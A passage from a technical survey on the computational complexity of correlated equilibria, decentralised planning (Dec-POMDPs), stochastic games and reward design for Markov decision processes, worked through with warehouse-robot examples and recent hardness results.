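Several results about markets and allocation also no longer depend on the conjecture. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) used it to show that it is PPAD-hard to find market prices at which every buyer gets a bundle within a small constant factor of their best, when each buyer's utility is a sum of piecewise-linear functions of each good. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) used it in the same way to show hardness at a constant error in a model for allocating items.

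The theorem holds only if the permitted fraction of failures is small. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found a polynomial-time algorithm that satisfies all but a fraction δ of a generalised circuit's gates to within ε, for any fixed ε > 0 and δ > 1/5.

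## Computing a correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws the joint action from a single distribution that all the agents know. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and every equilibrium condition is linear in them. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each agent randomises independently, so the probability of a joint action is a product of separate probabilities and the conditions are not linear.

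### A mediator at a crossing

Two warehouse robots meet at a narrow crossing and play the game of chicken:

| | Yield | Push on |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Push on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria. In each, one robot yields, the other pushes on, and welfare is 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each robot yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. Both robots push on and get nothing with probability 1/9.

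Let a be the probability that the mediator tells both robots to yield, b that it tells only the row robot to yield, c that it tells only the column robot to yield, and d that it tells both to push on. The linear program is to maximise 12a + 9b + 9c, where the four probabilities sum to 1 and

- 6a + 2b ≥ 7a, so that the row robot obeys when told to yield;
- 7c ≥ 6c + 2d, so that the row robot obeys when told to push on;
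- 6a + 2c ≥ 7a and 7b ≥ 6b + 2d, the same conditions for the column robot.

The two conditions on yielding simplify to a ≤ 2b and a ≤ 2c. Together they give a ≤ b + c, so a is at most 1/2. Welfare is at most 9 + 3a, which is 10.5 when a = 1/2. The only distribution that reaches 10.5 has a = 1/2, b = c = 1/4 and d = 0, and it gives each robot a payoff of 5.25. The best Nash equilibrium has welfare 9.33, so no lottery over the Nash equilibria can reach 10.5.

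A robot told to yield infers that the other robot will also yield with probability 2/3. Its expected payoff is 14/3 whether it obeys or not, so it has no reason to disobey. A robot told to push on knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by yielding. The recommendations have to be private, because a robot that knew both had been told to yield would push on.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition. Each agent decides whether to follow the mediator before it sees its recommendation, and its only alternative is one fixed action. With two actions per agent the two concepts are equivalent, because always pushing on differs from obeying only when the agent is told to yield. With three actions they can differ. Suppose two robots each choose dock A, dock B or the doorway. Each gets 3 if they meet at a dock, 1 if exactly one of them stands in the doorway, and 0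 otherwise. A mediator that sends both to A, both to B or both to the doorway, with probability 1/3 each, gives them 2 on average. A robot that committed to one fixed action instead would average at most 4/3, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a robot told to stand in the doorway gets 0 and could get 1 by going to a dock. No correlated equilibrium of this game ever recommends the doorway, since tossing a coin between the docks gives a robot a higher expected payoff whatever the other robot does.

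### The ellipsoid against hope

For a game written out as a full table, the linear program has polynomial size. For fifty robots with two actions each, it has about 10¹⁵ variables, one per joint action, but only 100 obedience conditions. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's "ellipsoid against hope" method exploits this imbalance. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) describes the method and repairs a flaw in it.

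Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each condition in the original and one condition for each variable in the original. Here the dual has 100 variables and 10¹⁵ conditions. Each variable is a non-negative weight on one act of disobedience, such as robot 7 pushing on when told to yield. The conditions require that, at every joint action, the weighted gains from disobedience add up to at least 1. If no such weights exist, the game has a correlated equilibrium.

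No weights make the total weighted gain positive for every combination of actions, because for any weights the agents can randomise so that this gain is zero on average. Suppose the weight on a robot's switching from yield to push is 1, and the weight on the opposite switch is 2. Let the robot yield with probability 2/3. The weighted flow from yield to push is then 2/3 × 1 and the flow back is 1/3 × 2, so the expected weighted gains from the two switches cancel. With more actions, these probabilities are the stationary distribution of a Markov chain whose transition rates are the weights, which a computer can find by solving linear equations.

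The ellipsoid method solves programs with too many conditions to list. It keeps an ellipsoid that must contain any solution and tests its centre. If the centre violates a condition, the method cuts away the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run the method on the dual, which they know has no solution. At each centre, they use the balancing probabilities to find a violated condition. After polynomially many cuts, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, and the method stops.

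The designer builds the correlated equilibrium from the cuts. Each cut comes from one set of independent mixed strategies, and together the cuts are enough to show that the dual has no solution. A small linear program, with one variable per cut, then finds weights for mixing these sets so that every obedience condition holds. The mediator picks a set at random according to the weights and draws each agent's action from it.

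The method needs each agent to have few enough actions to list, since the dual has a variable for every pair of that agent's actions. It also needs a fast way to compute an agent's expected payoff when all agents randomise independently. Graphical, polymatrix, symmetric and congestion games normally meet both requirements.

The flaw was that each cut averages many of the dual's conditions and may need more digits than any of them, so the final step can fail. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found a symmetric game with three agents and two actions on which the method cannot return an exact equilibrium. In *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010), they also showed that a modified version gets within ε in time polynomial in the game's size and log(1/ε). Jiang and Leyton-Brown restored exactness by turning each set of mixed strategies into a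 single joint action. They go through the agents one by one and fix each agent's action so that the expected total gain from disobedience stays at or below zero. Each cut is then one of the dual's own conditions, and the mediator needs only a list of polynomially many joint actions. The fifty robots always have an equilibrium with at most 101 joint actions.

### Finding the best one

Finding the best correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding an arbitrary one when the game is given as a full payoff table, as in the crossing example, but it is often NP-hard when the game is described compactly.

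Suppose each robot in a group picks one of two radio channels and gets a payoff of 1 for every nearby robot on the other channel. If every robot picks by tossing a fair coin, none can raise its expected payoff by choosing differently, so the coin tosses are an equilibrium that is trivial to find. On average, they put half of the neighbouring pairs on different channels. The assignment that separates the most pairs is also an equilibrium, because any switch that benefited a robot would separate more pairs. The highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium is therefore the total from this assignment, and finding the assignment is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

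Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved NP-hardness for most of the compact classes their method covers. The exceptions include graphical games on tree-like networks, and games with a fixed number of actions in which an agent's payoff depends only on how many others take each action.

The problem is even harder in extensive-form games, which are trees of moves where agents may not see everything, as in poker. A strategy in such a game specifies a choice for every situation the agent might face, so thirty yes/no decisions give over a billion strategies. If the mediator recommends whole strategies before play begins, deciding whether some correlated equilibrium has welfare above a threshold is EXPTIME-hard, according to *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, without relying on any unproved assumption.

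### Strategy sets too large to list

For decades, no one knew how hard it was to find any correlated equilibrium when agents have too many strategies to list. Theorists usually thought of correlated equilibria as the tractable alternative to Nash equilibria. In October 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in some of these games, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

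Their simplest hard case has two agents. Each chooses d numbers between 0 and 1, such as the settings of a controller, so its strategy is a point in a d-dimensional cube. The game depends on a continuous function f from the cube to itself. The first agent chooses x and the second chooses y, with utilities

u₁ = −‖x − y‖² and u₂ = −‖y − f(x)‖².

The first agent chooses a point x and wants it to equal the second agent's point y, while the second agent wants y to equal f(x). In a Nash equilibrium x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f, and finding such a point is PPAD-hard.

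A mediator who recommends a point to each agent relaxes this requirement. An agent that wants to be close to an uncertain target does best to choose the target's average. So any x recommended to the first agent must be the average of the points y that the second might have been told. Each y must be the average of the images f(x′) of the points x′ that the first might have been told. Every recommended x is therefore a weighted average of images of recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set with this property a fixed set.

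A fixed set need not be near a fixed point. For f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1, the only fixed point is 1/2, but {0, 1} is a fixed set because f swaps 0 and 1. To prove hardness, one has to show that a fast method for finding fixed sets would also find fixed points.

Cycles like this one are easy to deal with. Replace f by a function that moves each point only a fraction α of the way to its image:

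f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x).

This map has the same fixed points as f. A cycle of k points takes k steps of length at most α, so all its points lie within kα of one another. The steps around a cycle sum to zero, so the average of f(x) − x over its points is also zero. If f changes no faster than its input, f(x) − x differs by at most 2kα between any two of these points, so it is within 2kα of zero at each. For a cycle of up to 1,000 points, setting α to 0.000005 guarantees that f(x) − x is within 0.01 of zero at every point.

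In a general fixed set, a point may be an average of the images of many others, so no single chain of short steps keeps the points together. The solution was to run r copies of f side by side, each with its own step size α. A fixed set of the combined function has k members, each consisting of one point per copy, and the same weights must work in every copy.

If α shrinks to zero while the weights stay the same, the images merge with the points, so each point becomes a weighted average of the points the weights connect it to. The point that lies furthest in some direction can be such an average only if the points being averaged lie equally far in that direction. This holds in every direction, so all points connected by the weights must coincide. The average of f(x) − x is still zero, so the common point is a fixed point of f.

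A computer can use only finitely many step sizes. An argument about the entropy of the weights shows that if the set has at most K members, trying a number of step sizes proportional to log K guarantees that one of them behaves almost like the limit. The step sizes shrink by a constant factor from one copy to the next, so the smallest is K raised to a fixed negative power, and the fixed set must be at least that accurate. Anagnostides and colleagues had worked on fixed sets for most of a year and could handle sets of constant size in low dimensions. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra supplied the argument that uses several step sizes.

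The construction also gives an unconditional lower bound for algorithms that can learn about the game only by querying the agents' utilities at strategies of their choice. Finding a fixed point of f from its values alone takes exponentially many evaluations in the worst case. The copies increase the dimension only by a logarithmic factor, so finding the correlated equilibrium takes at least 2^(Ω(d/log d)) queries, even for a randomised algorithm that may fail a third of the time. The bound does not apply to algorithms that read the formula for f, for which the evidence of hardness is PPAD-completeness.

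### What the theorem covers

For every constant C there is a constant c such that it is PPAD-hard to find a correlated equilibrium with error at most d^(−c) in which the mediator's list has at most d^C joint strategies. Any polynomial-time algorithm that writes out such a list meets this limit for some C. Through randomised reductions, the result also extends to algorithms that output a sampling program instead of a list, provided that the allowed error shrinks as the number of possible samples grows.

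The precision matters more, because approximate fixed sets are easy to find if the list may grow as the error shrinks. An algorithm can start at any point, apply f repeatedly, and give equal weight to the first 1/ε points. A hundred points are enough for an error of 0.01. So if PPAD ≠ P, the theorem rules out algorithms that run in time polynomial in d and the number of digits of precision, but not those that run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

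Utilities in the imitation game are quadratic in the agent's own strategy. In many other models they are linear, and linear inequalities define what each agent may choose. To cover these models, Anagnostides and colleagues moved the quadratic penalty into the inequalities. An extra variable stands for x², and a short list of inequalities keeps it above a chain of straight segments close to the curve. Each further level doubles the number of segments and divides the error by four, so ten levels give 1,024 segments and an error below 0.0000003. The resulting games are PPAD-hard at exponentially small error. For polynomially small error, the proof also assumes the PCP theorem for PPAD. OpenAI has announced a proof of that theorem.

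Extensive-form games have more structure than these, and no hardness proof covers them in general. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* shows that, for any number of agents, finding an exact correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. The problem becomes PPAD-complete, even for two agents, if the mediator's list must be very short.

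The proof combines an ordinary two-agent game with a guessing game in which each agent picks one of m labels. One agent wants the labels to match and the other wants them to differ. In any equilibrium the labels must be unpredictable, which takes at least m² joint recommendations. If the ordinary game has 10 actions per agent, m is 8,192, and the limit on the number of joint recommendations is only 0.2% above m². With so few extra recommendations, the agents' actions in the ordinary game must be almost uncorrelated, so they form an approximate Nash equilibrium. The argument fails with a higher limit, and it is unknown whether the problem is still hard in that case.

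### Fewer ways to disobey

A designer can also weaken the equilibrium by requiring only that players can't gain from certain kinds of deviation. Suppose the mediator recommends a speed between 0 and 1. Always driving at 0.8 is a constant deviation, and driving at half the recommended speed is a linear one. Obeying recommendations up to 0.7 and stopping for higher ones is neither constant nor linear. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players can't gain from constant deviations. In a linear correlated equilibrium they can't gain from linear ones, and in a full correlated equilibrium they can't gain from any deviation.

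*Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) describes how the original ellipsoid against hope depends on a short list of actions, and extends it to restricted deviations. The restriction helps because the dual then needs only enough variables to describe a deviation, instead of one for every pair of strategies. At each step, the algorithm must find strategies from which a given deviation brings no gain. If the deviation is linear, the algorithm can solve linear equations for a point that the deviation leaves unchanged. If the deviation is more complicated but utilities are linear, the algorithm only needs a distribution whose average the deviation leaves unchanged, which it can find in polynomial time. With curved utilities, the average is not enough, and the algorithm would in general need a fixed set.

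*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows what remains tractable when strategy sets are too large to list. In the table, d is the dimension of the strategy sets, and the number of agents is fixed.

| Deviations | What an algorithm can achieve |
|---|---|
| Constant (coarse) | Polynomial time in d and 1/ε, by standard learning methods |
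| Linear | Polynomial time in d and log(1/ε) |
| Polynomials of fixed degree | The same if utilities are linear or quadratic; polynomial in d and 1/ε for other concave utilities |
| All | Polynomial time for each fixed ε, with an exponent that grows roughly as 1/ε |

The guarantee in the last row is of limited use because a bound of d^(1/ε) is about 6 × 10¹⁴ when d = 30 and ε = 0.1, even before any hidden factors. The known schemes rely on learning, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove that learning cannot do much better in the worst case.

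Coarse equilibria can also become hard to find, for example if the mediator may mix only a few sets of independent strategies. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that finding them is PPAD-hard in games over many steps in which one agent controls how the state changes.

### When to add a mediator

A mediator is worth adding when each agent has few actions. Computing a correlated equilibrium then takes polynomial time, and the robots at the crossing gain 12% over their mixed equilibrium. But the general method does not guarantee a good equilibrium. On a network where every neighbouring pair could be on different channels, it can return the equilibrium in which agents choose channels by coin toss, which achieves half of the possible welfare.

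For agents that carry out long plans or choose many continuous settings, a mediator no longer makes the computation easy in general. Restricting the mediator to publicly announcing one of several Nash equilibria does not help, because any lottery over Nash equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium and is therefore also hard to find in the hard games above.

The kind of equilibrium the designer needs therefore depends heavily on what the designer can enforce. If the leasing firms must sign up before they see any recommendations, and the operator's software then drives the robots, a coarse equilibrium is enough. If each robot sees its recommendation and remains free to act, a coarse equilibrium may be too weak, because it may include a recommendation to stand in the doorway. Protection against linear deviations is stronger, but a robot that can learn a rule such as "obey up to 0.7" may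 still find a profitable way to disobey.

Checking a proposed distribution is much easier than finding one. In an extensive-form game, a computer can work backwards through the tree to find the most an agent could gain by deviating after each recommendation. In the concave games above, it can find this maximum gain by maximising a concave function. A designer can therefore measure how far its mediator is from a full correlated equilibrium, even without an efficient way to compute one. An agent that knows the distribution can run the same calculation, so the designer can't assume that profitable deviations will go unnoticed.

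## Agents that act over many steps

A warehouse robot makes thousands of decisions a day, and each one affects what it can do next. The standard model of a single agent making such decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent always sees the current state and tries to maximise its expected total reward.

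Suppose a robot can either deliver a parcel, which earns 5, or recharge, which earns nothing and fills the battery. A delivery on a full battery leaves the battery low half the time. A delivery on a low battery strands the robot half the time, and a stranded robot earns nothing more. Backward induction finds the best plan by starting from the last step. The table gives the best action and the expected total earnings from then on.

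| Steps left | Full battery | Low battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliver, 5 | Deliver, 5 |
| 2 | Deliver, 10 | Deliver, 7.5 |
| 3 | Deliver, 13.75 | Recharge, 10 |

When three steps remain and the battery is low, a delivery would be worth 5 plus half of 7.5, or 8.75, so the robot should recharge. Each row depends only on the row above it, so the method takes polynomial time. For a thousand states, ten actions and a hundred steps, it takes about a billion operations.

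The problem gets harder if the robot has only an unreliable battery gauge. The model is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the best action can depend on every reading so far. With two possible readings per step, thirty steps produce over a billion histories. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether any policy earns at least a given total is PSPACE-complete when there are fewer steps than states. A polynomial-time algorithm therefore exists only if P = PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out.

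A lone agent has the advantage that it can replace its history with a belief (the probability of each state given what it has observed) and then work out the best action for its current situation.

### Two agents that want the same thing

In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several agents share one reward, but each must act on its own observations alone. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that this planning problem is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and fewer steps than states, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general. If EXP ≠ NEXP, which has not been proved, no exponential-time algorithm can either.

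The proof starts from a tiling problem. The input lists some types of square tile, the pairs of types that may go side by side, the pairs that may go one above the other, and a number n. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill an n × n grid under these rules, with a specified type in the upper left corner. Because the input gives n in binary, the grid can be exponentially larger than the input, and the problem is NEXP-complete.

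Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a game for two agents. The environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile type, and both get a reward of −1 if their answers fail any of these checks:

- If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same.
- If the first position is the upper left corner, its tile must be the specified type.
- If the first position is directly left of the second, the two tiles must be allowed side by side.
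- If the first position is directly above the second, the two tiles must be allowed in that order.

Otherwise both get 0. If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand and always get 0. Conversely, if their expected reward is 0, no pair of positions ever fails a check. The first check then ensures that both agents use the same tiling, and the other checks ensure that this tiling is valid.

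A 2 × 2 grid shows what happens when no valid tiling exists. The upper left tile must be red. From left to right, neighboring tiles must be red then blue, or blue then red. From top to bottom, they must be red then blue, or blue then blue. The upper right and lower left tiles must therefore both be blue, so the lower right tile must be red to fit beside the lower left tile and blue to fit beneath the upper right one. There are sixteen equally likely pairs of positions, and the agents' best plan fails on one of them, for an expected reward of −1/16. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would always get 0, because they could name two tiles that fit that particular pair, even though their choices across all pairs would not form a single tiling.

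Without communication, the first agent's best answer at one position depends on the second agent's answers at that position and its neighbours. Those answers depend on the first agent's answers at further positions, so the agents have to choose every answer in the table in advance. A lone agent could plan from its current belief about the state, but these two have separate views of the state, and no single belief summarises what they both know.

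The reduction must also keep the game's description short, so it can't list every grid position as a state. Instead, the environment draws the positions one bit at a time, and the state records only the latest bit, a counter and the progress of each comparison. A small automaton can check whether one number is the next after another by reading their binary digits from the right as they arrive in turn. Going from 5 (101) to 6 (110), for example, the trailing ones become zeros, the next zero becomes a one, and any remaining digits stay the same. For n = 2⁵⁰, the agents receive 200 bits in total, but each needs an answer for every one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible positions.

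Both agents in this game have the same objective, and the designer has specified it correctly. The difficulty comes entirely from the agents having separate information. So a designer who has removed every conflict of interest from a fleet of agents may still be unable to compute how the fleet should act.

The problem remains NEXP-hard even in a Dec-MDP, where the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. The conference paper proved NEXP-completeness for three such agents by adding one that sees everything but has only one action. In the 2002 journal version, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that two agents are enough for NEXP-hardness. Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that approximating the best plan is also NEXP-hard. With no limit on the number of steps, the Dec-POMDP problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

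### Restrictions that make teamwork easier

If the agents share all their observations immediately, the team becomes a single agent that chooses joint actions. The problem is then a POMDP, or an MDP if the shared observations reveal the state. But communication can take time that robots would otherwise spend on physical work, and there can be too many joint actions to search easily. Fifty robots with two actions each have about 10¹⁵ joint actions in every state.

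The designer can instead require the agents to be independent. Each robot's actions then affect only its own part of the state, and its observations depend only on that part. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that solving a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations is NP-complete. Each robot can choose its action from its current local state instead of its full history, so a plan is short enough to write down and check. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the team also has a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty. Without independence, the problem remains NEXP-complete even with goal states.

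Independence is a severe restriction for a warehouse. It allows robots to share a reward that depends on what all of them do, but it rules out one robot blocking another's aisle, because that would change where the other can go. The assumption suits robots that work in separate areas much better than robots that meet at crossings.

When the robots in a large fleet are interchangeable, symmetry means the designer only needs to know how many follow each policy. Fifty robots with three candidate policies have 1,326 possible counts, compared with 7 × 10²³ assignments of policies to individual robots. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, use this kind of counting to make planning tractable in the number of agents. Earlier methods counted agents with the same actions and observations, which shortened the model but still left too many policies to search. Planning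 over many steps is still hard, though, because the problem is NEXP-hard even with two agents.

Many real tasks may also need less coordination than the tiling game. Worst-case hardness does not show that a particular benchmark is difficult, so *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) proposes measures of how much partial observation and decentralised coordination matter for solving it.

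### When objectives differ

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, also called Markov games, in 1953. All agents see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. If the game has no fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as one now.

When two agents have opposite rewards, every state has a well-defined value. Shapley's method starts with a guess for each value, solves a one-step zero-sum game at every state using those guesses as the future values, and repeats with the results. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error by a factor of 100, but if γ is within 2⁻⁵⁰ of 1, the same bound exceeds 10¹⁵ rounds. Such a γ can be written in about fifty bits, so the method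 can take time exponential in the length of the input.

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) gives an algorithm that approximates these values in quasi-polynomial time. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the vector of true values. In each round, it works out which side of the cube it can safely move inwards for each state, and the cube's sides shrink to 7/8 of their length. No polynomial-time algorithm is known in general, but *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives one for games with long-run average rewards in which the agents take turns and only a fixed number of positions involve chance. Its running time is N^(O(2^k)), where N is the size of the game and k is the number of chance positions.

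When the agents' interests only partly conflict, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a game with one state, but a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute. In a stochastic game, the difficulty of computing a coarse correlated equilibrium for every state depends on whether the mediator's policy can be time-dependent. A stationary policy uses the same rule whenever a state recurs, whereas a time-dependent policy can also use the step number.

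Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find, even with two agents, a constant discount factor and a constant error. In their hard games the agents take turns, so only one agent's action matters in each state. The mediator also draws a new recommendation at every visit to a state, so it has no other relevant action to correlate the recommendation with. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore gives a Nash equilibrium. Action probabilities can then represent the numbers in a circuit, as in the gadget proof, and moves between states act as the wires.

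This PPAD-hardness is unconditional if no agent may gain much by deviating, whatever the starting state. If the gain only has to be small on average over starting states, the proof for constant error also needs the PCP theorem for PPAD. OpenAI has announced a proof of that theorem.

Time-dependent equilibria avoid the circularity. At γ = 0.9, rewards after step 44 have less than 1% of the total weight, so a designer who accepts that error can ignore them. At step 44, each state is then an ordinary one-step game, and a linear program can find a coarse correlated equilibrium. The expected payoffs from that equilibrium become the future values for step 43, and the designer repeats the process back to the first step. However, the designer has to store 44 rules for each state instead of one, and the agents must all keep track of the current step.

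Daskalakis and colleagues also gave an algorithm that lets agents learn such an equilibrium without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities in advance. The number of trial runs grows linearly with the number of agents, while earlier methods either needed exponentially many or produced policies that depended on the whole history. The agents need shared random bits.

Shared randomness can also help when policies cannot depend on the time step. For games where one agent controls all the transitions, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* describes how learning algorithms can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium if the mediator draws one random seed at the start. The seed selects a stationary policy for every agent and can link their behaviour in different states. The problem is PPAD-hard only when the mediator must draw afresh at each visit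 to a state, with no memory of the seed.

### Revealing the whole plan in advance

A traffic coordinator may prefer to send each vehicle its complete plan before departure to avoid staying in contact. The plans must then deter more deviations, because a vehicle can use its later instructions to change its earlier actions. A distribution over complete plans is a normal-form correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying its plan.

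*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows why ordinary backward induction fails here. In a warehouse version of its example, robot 1 can take a side route worth 1.25 or enter a junction where it meets robot 2. If both choose lane A, robot 1 gets 2 and robot 2 gets 1. If both choose lane B, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose different lanes, both get 0. A mediator tosses a coin to choose one lane for both. Robot 1 expects 1.5 from the junction, so under backward induction it enters. But if robot 1 sees from its plan that it will be sent to lane B, it takes the side route, because the junction is then worth only 1.

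The remedy is a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, in which an agent's expected payoff from obeying is the same whichever action it is told to take. The coin toss at the junction fails this condition because robot 1 gets 2 when told A and 1 when told B. It would meet the condition if each robot got 1 from either lane. Every Nash equilibrium also meets it, because an agent that randomises must be indifferent between the actions it uses. A constant-expectation correlated equilibrium therefore always exists.

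The October 2026 algorithm works backwards through the game. At each state, it adds the future values to the immediate rewards and tries a grid of target payoffs for the agents. For each combination of targets, it uses a linear program to look for a correlated equilibrium in which every recommendation gives each agent a payoff close to its target. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently, so an agent that sees its whole plan learns nothing from one state's recommendation about what the others will do in another state, and almost nothing about its own future payoff.

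The running time is

S(AH/ε)^(O(n)),

times a polynomial in the number of digits in the input, where S is the number of states, A the largest number of actions per agent, H the number of steps, n the number of agents and ε the permitted gain from deviating. For a fixed number of agents, this is polynomial in 1/ε. The earlier general methods for correlated equilibria with large strategy sets were polynomial only for a fixed ε.

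The algorithm is practical only with few agents. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, the grid has 101 targets per agent, so the algorithm solves up to 10,201 linear programs at each state for two agents and up to about ten billion for five. It also needs a central computer that knows the full model, and every agent must see the state.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that some of these limits are unavoidable if the mediator draws recommendations independently across states. The problem is then PPAD-hard even with two steps, both for many agents with two actions each and an error proportional to 1/n, and for three agents and an exponentially small error.

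For many agents, the proof starts from a polymatrix game with two actions, 0 and 1. Let d be an agent's gain from playing 1 instead of 0, which depends on its neighbours' actions. The proof changes the agent's payoffs to roughly 1/2 + d/4 for action 0 and 1/2 + d/2 for action 1, so the agent still prefers action 1 exactly when d is positive. The agent obeys a recommendation to play 0 only if d is zero or negative on average, so its expected payoff is then at most 1/2. When it obeys a recommendation to play 1, its expected payoff is at least 1/2.

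A constant-expectation equilibrium requires these two payoffs to be equal, so both are 1/2 and the agent is indifferent. The agents could therefore randomise independently with the same overall probabilities and none would gain by deviating, so those probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A further two-step construction extends the hardness result to Markov games. It is an open question whether a mediator that correlates its recommendations across states could avoid this obstacle when there are many agents.

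## Writing a reward for a single agent

A designer who can predict how an agent will respond to a reward can try to work backwards from the desired behaviour to a reward that produces it. With one agent, there are no equilibria to choose between. The designer is given a Markov decision process without its rewards and a description of the behaviour, and must find a reward for each action in each state so that the agent's optimal policy shows that behaviour. The difficulty depends on how freely the designer can set the rewards and how they describe the behaviour.

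### One policy, one linear program

A designer who can choose any rewards can induce a particular policy by rewarding that policy's action in each state with 1 and every other action with 0, since the agent cannot do better than collect 1 at every step. The problem becomes nontrivial when rewards already exist and changing them is costly, for example because they are payments to a leasing firm.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, write the requirement that a policy π be optimal as a list of linear constraints. In slightly simplified form, they are:

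- Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a, summing over next states s′;
- V(s) = Q(s, π(s)), for every state s;
- Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + m, for every action a other than π(s).

Here R is the new reward, γ the discount factor, P the transition probabilities and m a small margin that prevents ties. Q(s, a) is the agent's expected total reward if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Since the designer knows P and γ, every constraint is linear in the unknowns R, Q and V. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes to the old reward gives a linear program. Banihashem and colleagues instead minimise the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards, which can also be done in polynomial time.

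Take the delivery robot from the previous section, with no fixed end and γ = 0.5. Always delivering is worth 8.89 from a full battery and 6.67 from a low one. Recharging on a low battery is worth only 4.44, so the robot risks getting stranded. Suppose the designer wants it to recharge, and can add x to the reward for recharging on a low battery, subtract y from the reward for delivering on a low battery, and add z to the reward for delivering on a full one. Ignoring the margin, the constraints reduce to

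0.9x + y + 0.6z ≥ 2.

The smallest total change is to cut the reward for low-battery deliveries by 2. A bonus for recharging would have to be larger, at 2.22, because it also makes having a low battery more valuable, and the robot's battery is still low after a low-battery delivery half the time.

The designer can also check any proposed reward by solving another linear program to find the agent's optimal policy. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that computing this policy becomes NP-hard if the agent can see how its next two or more moves would turn out before it acts. With one move of look-ahead, it still takes polynomial time.

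### Behaviour that no reward can describe

Designers often accept more than one policy. Suppose a robot alternates between two aisles whatever it does, and may keep left or right as long as it does the same in both. Let w₁ and w₂ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two aisles, which are the same under every policy. The value of keeping left in aisle 1 and right in aisle 2 is then

V(left, right) = w₁R(1, left) + w₂R(2, right),

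and the other three policies have values of the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left).

If both consistent policies are optimal, with value M, the left side is 2M, so the values of the two inconsistent policies must also sum to 2M. Neither value can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes the two consistent policies optimal therefore makes the inconsistent ones optimal too. The designer cannot achieve even the weaker goal of making both consistent policies better than both inconsistent ones, because the two sums would then differ.

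Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the opposite of this example, in which the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. They show that there are sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories that no reward on states and actions can capture. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a reward can capture a set of policies exactly when the set consists of all policies that stick to a list of allowed actions for each state. So no reward can make an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy.

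These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible sets in nearly every setting. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less similar.

The designer can often avoid the problem by giving the reward a memory. If the state records which side the robot kept to in the last aisle, a reward can penalise switching. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which use a small automaton to track what has happened so far, can express a ranking of the kind that ordinary rewards cannot. But each extra bit of memory can double the number of states.

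### Finding the reward when there is one

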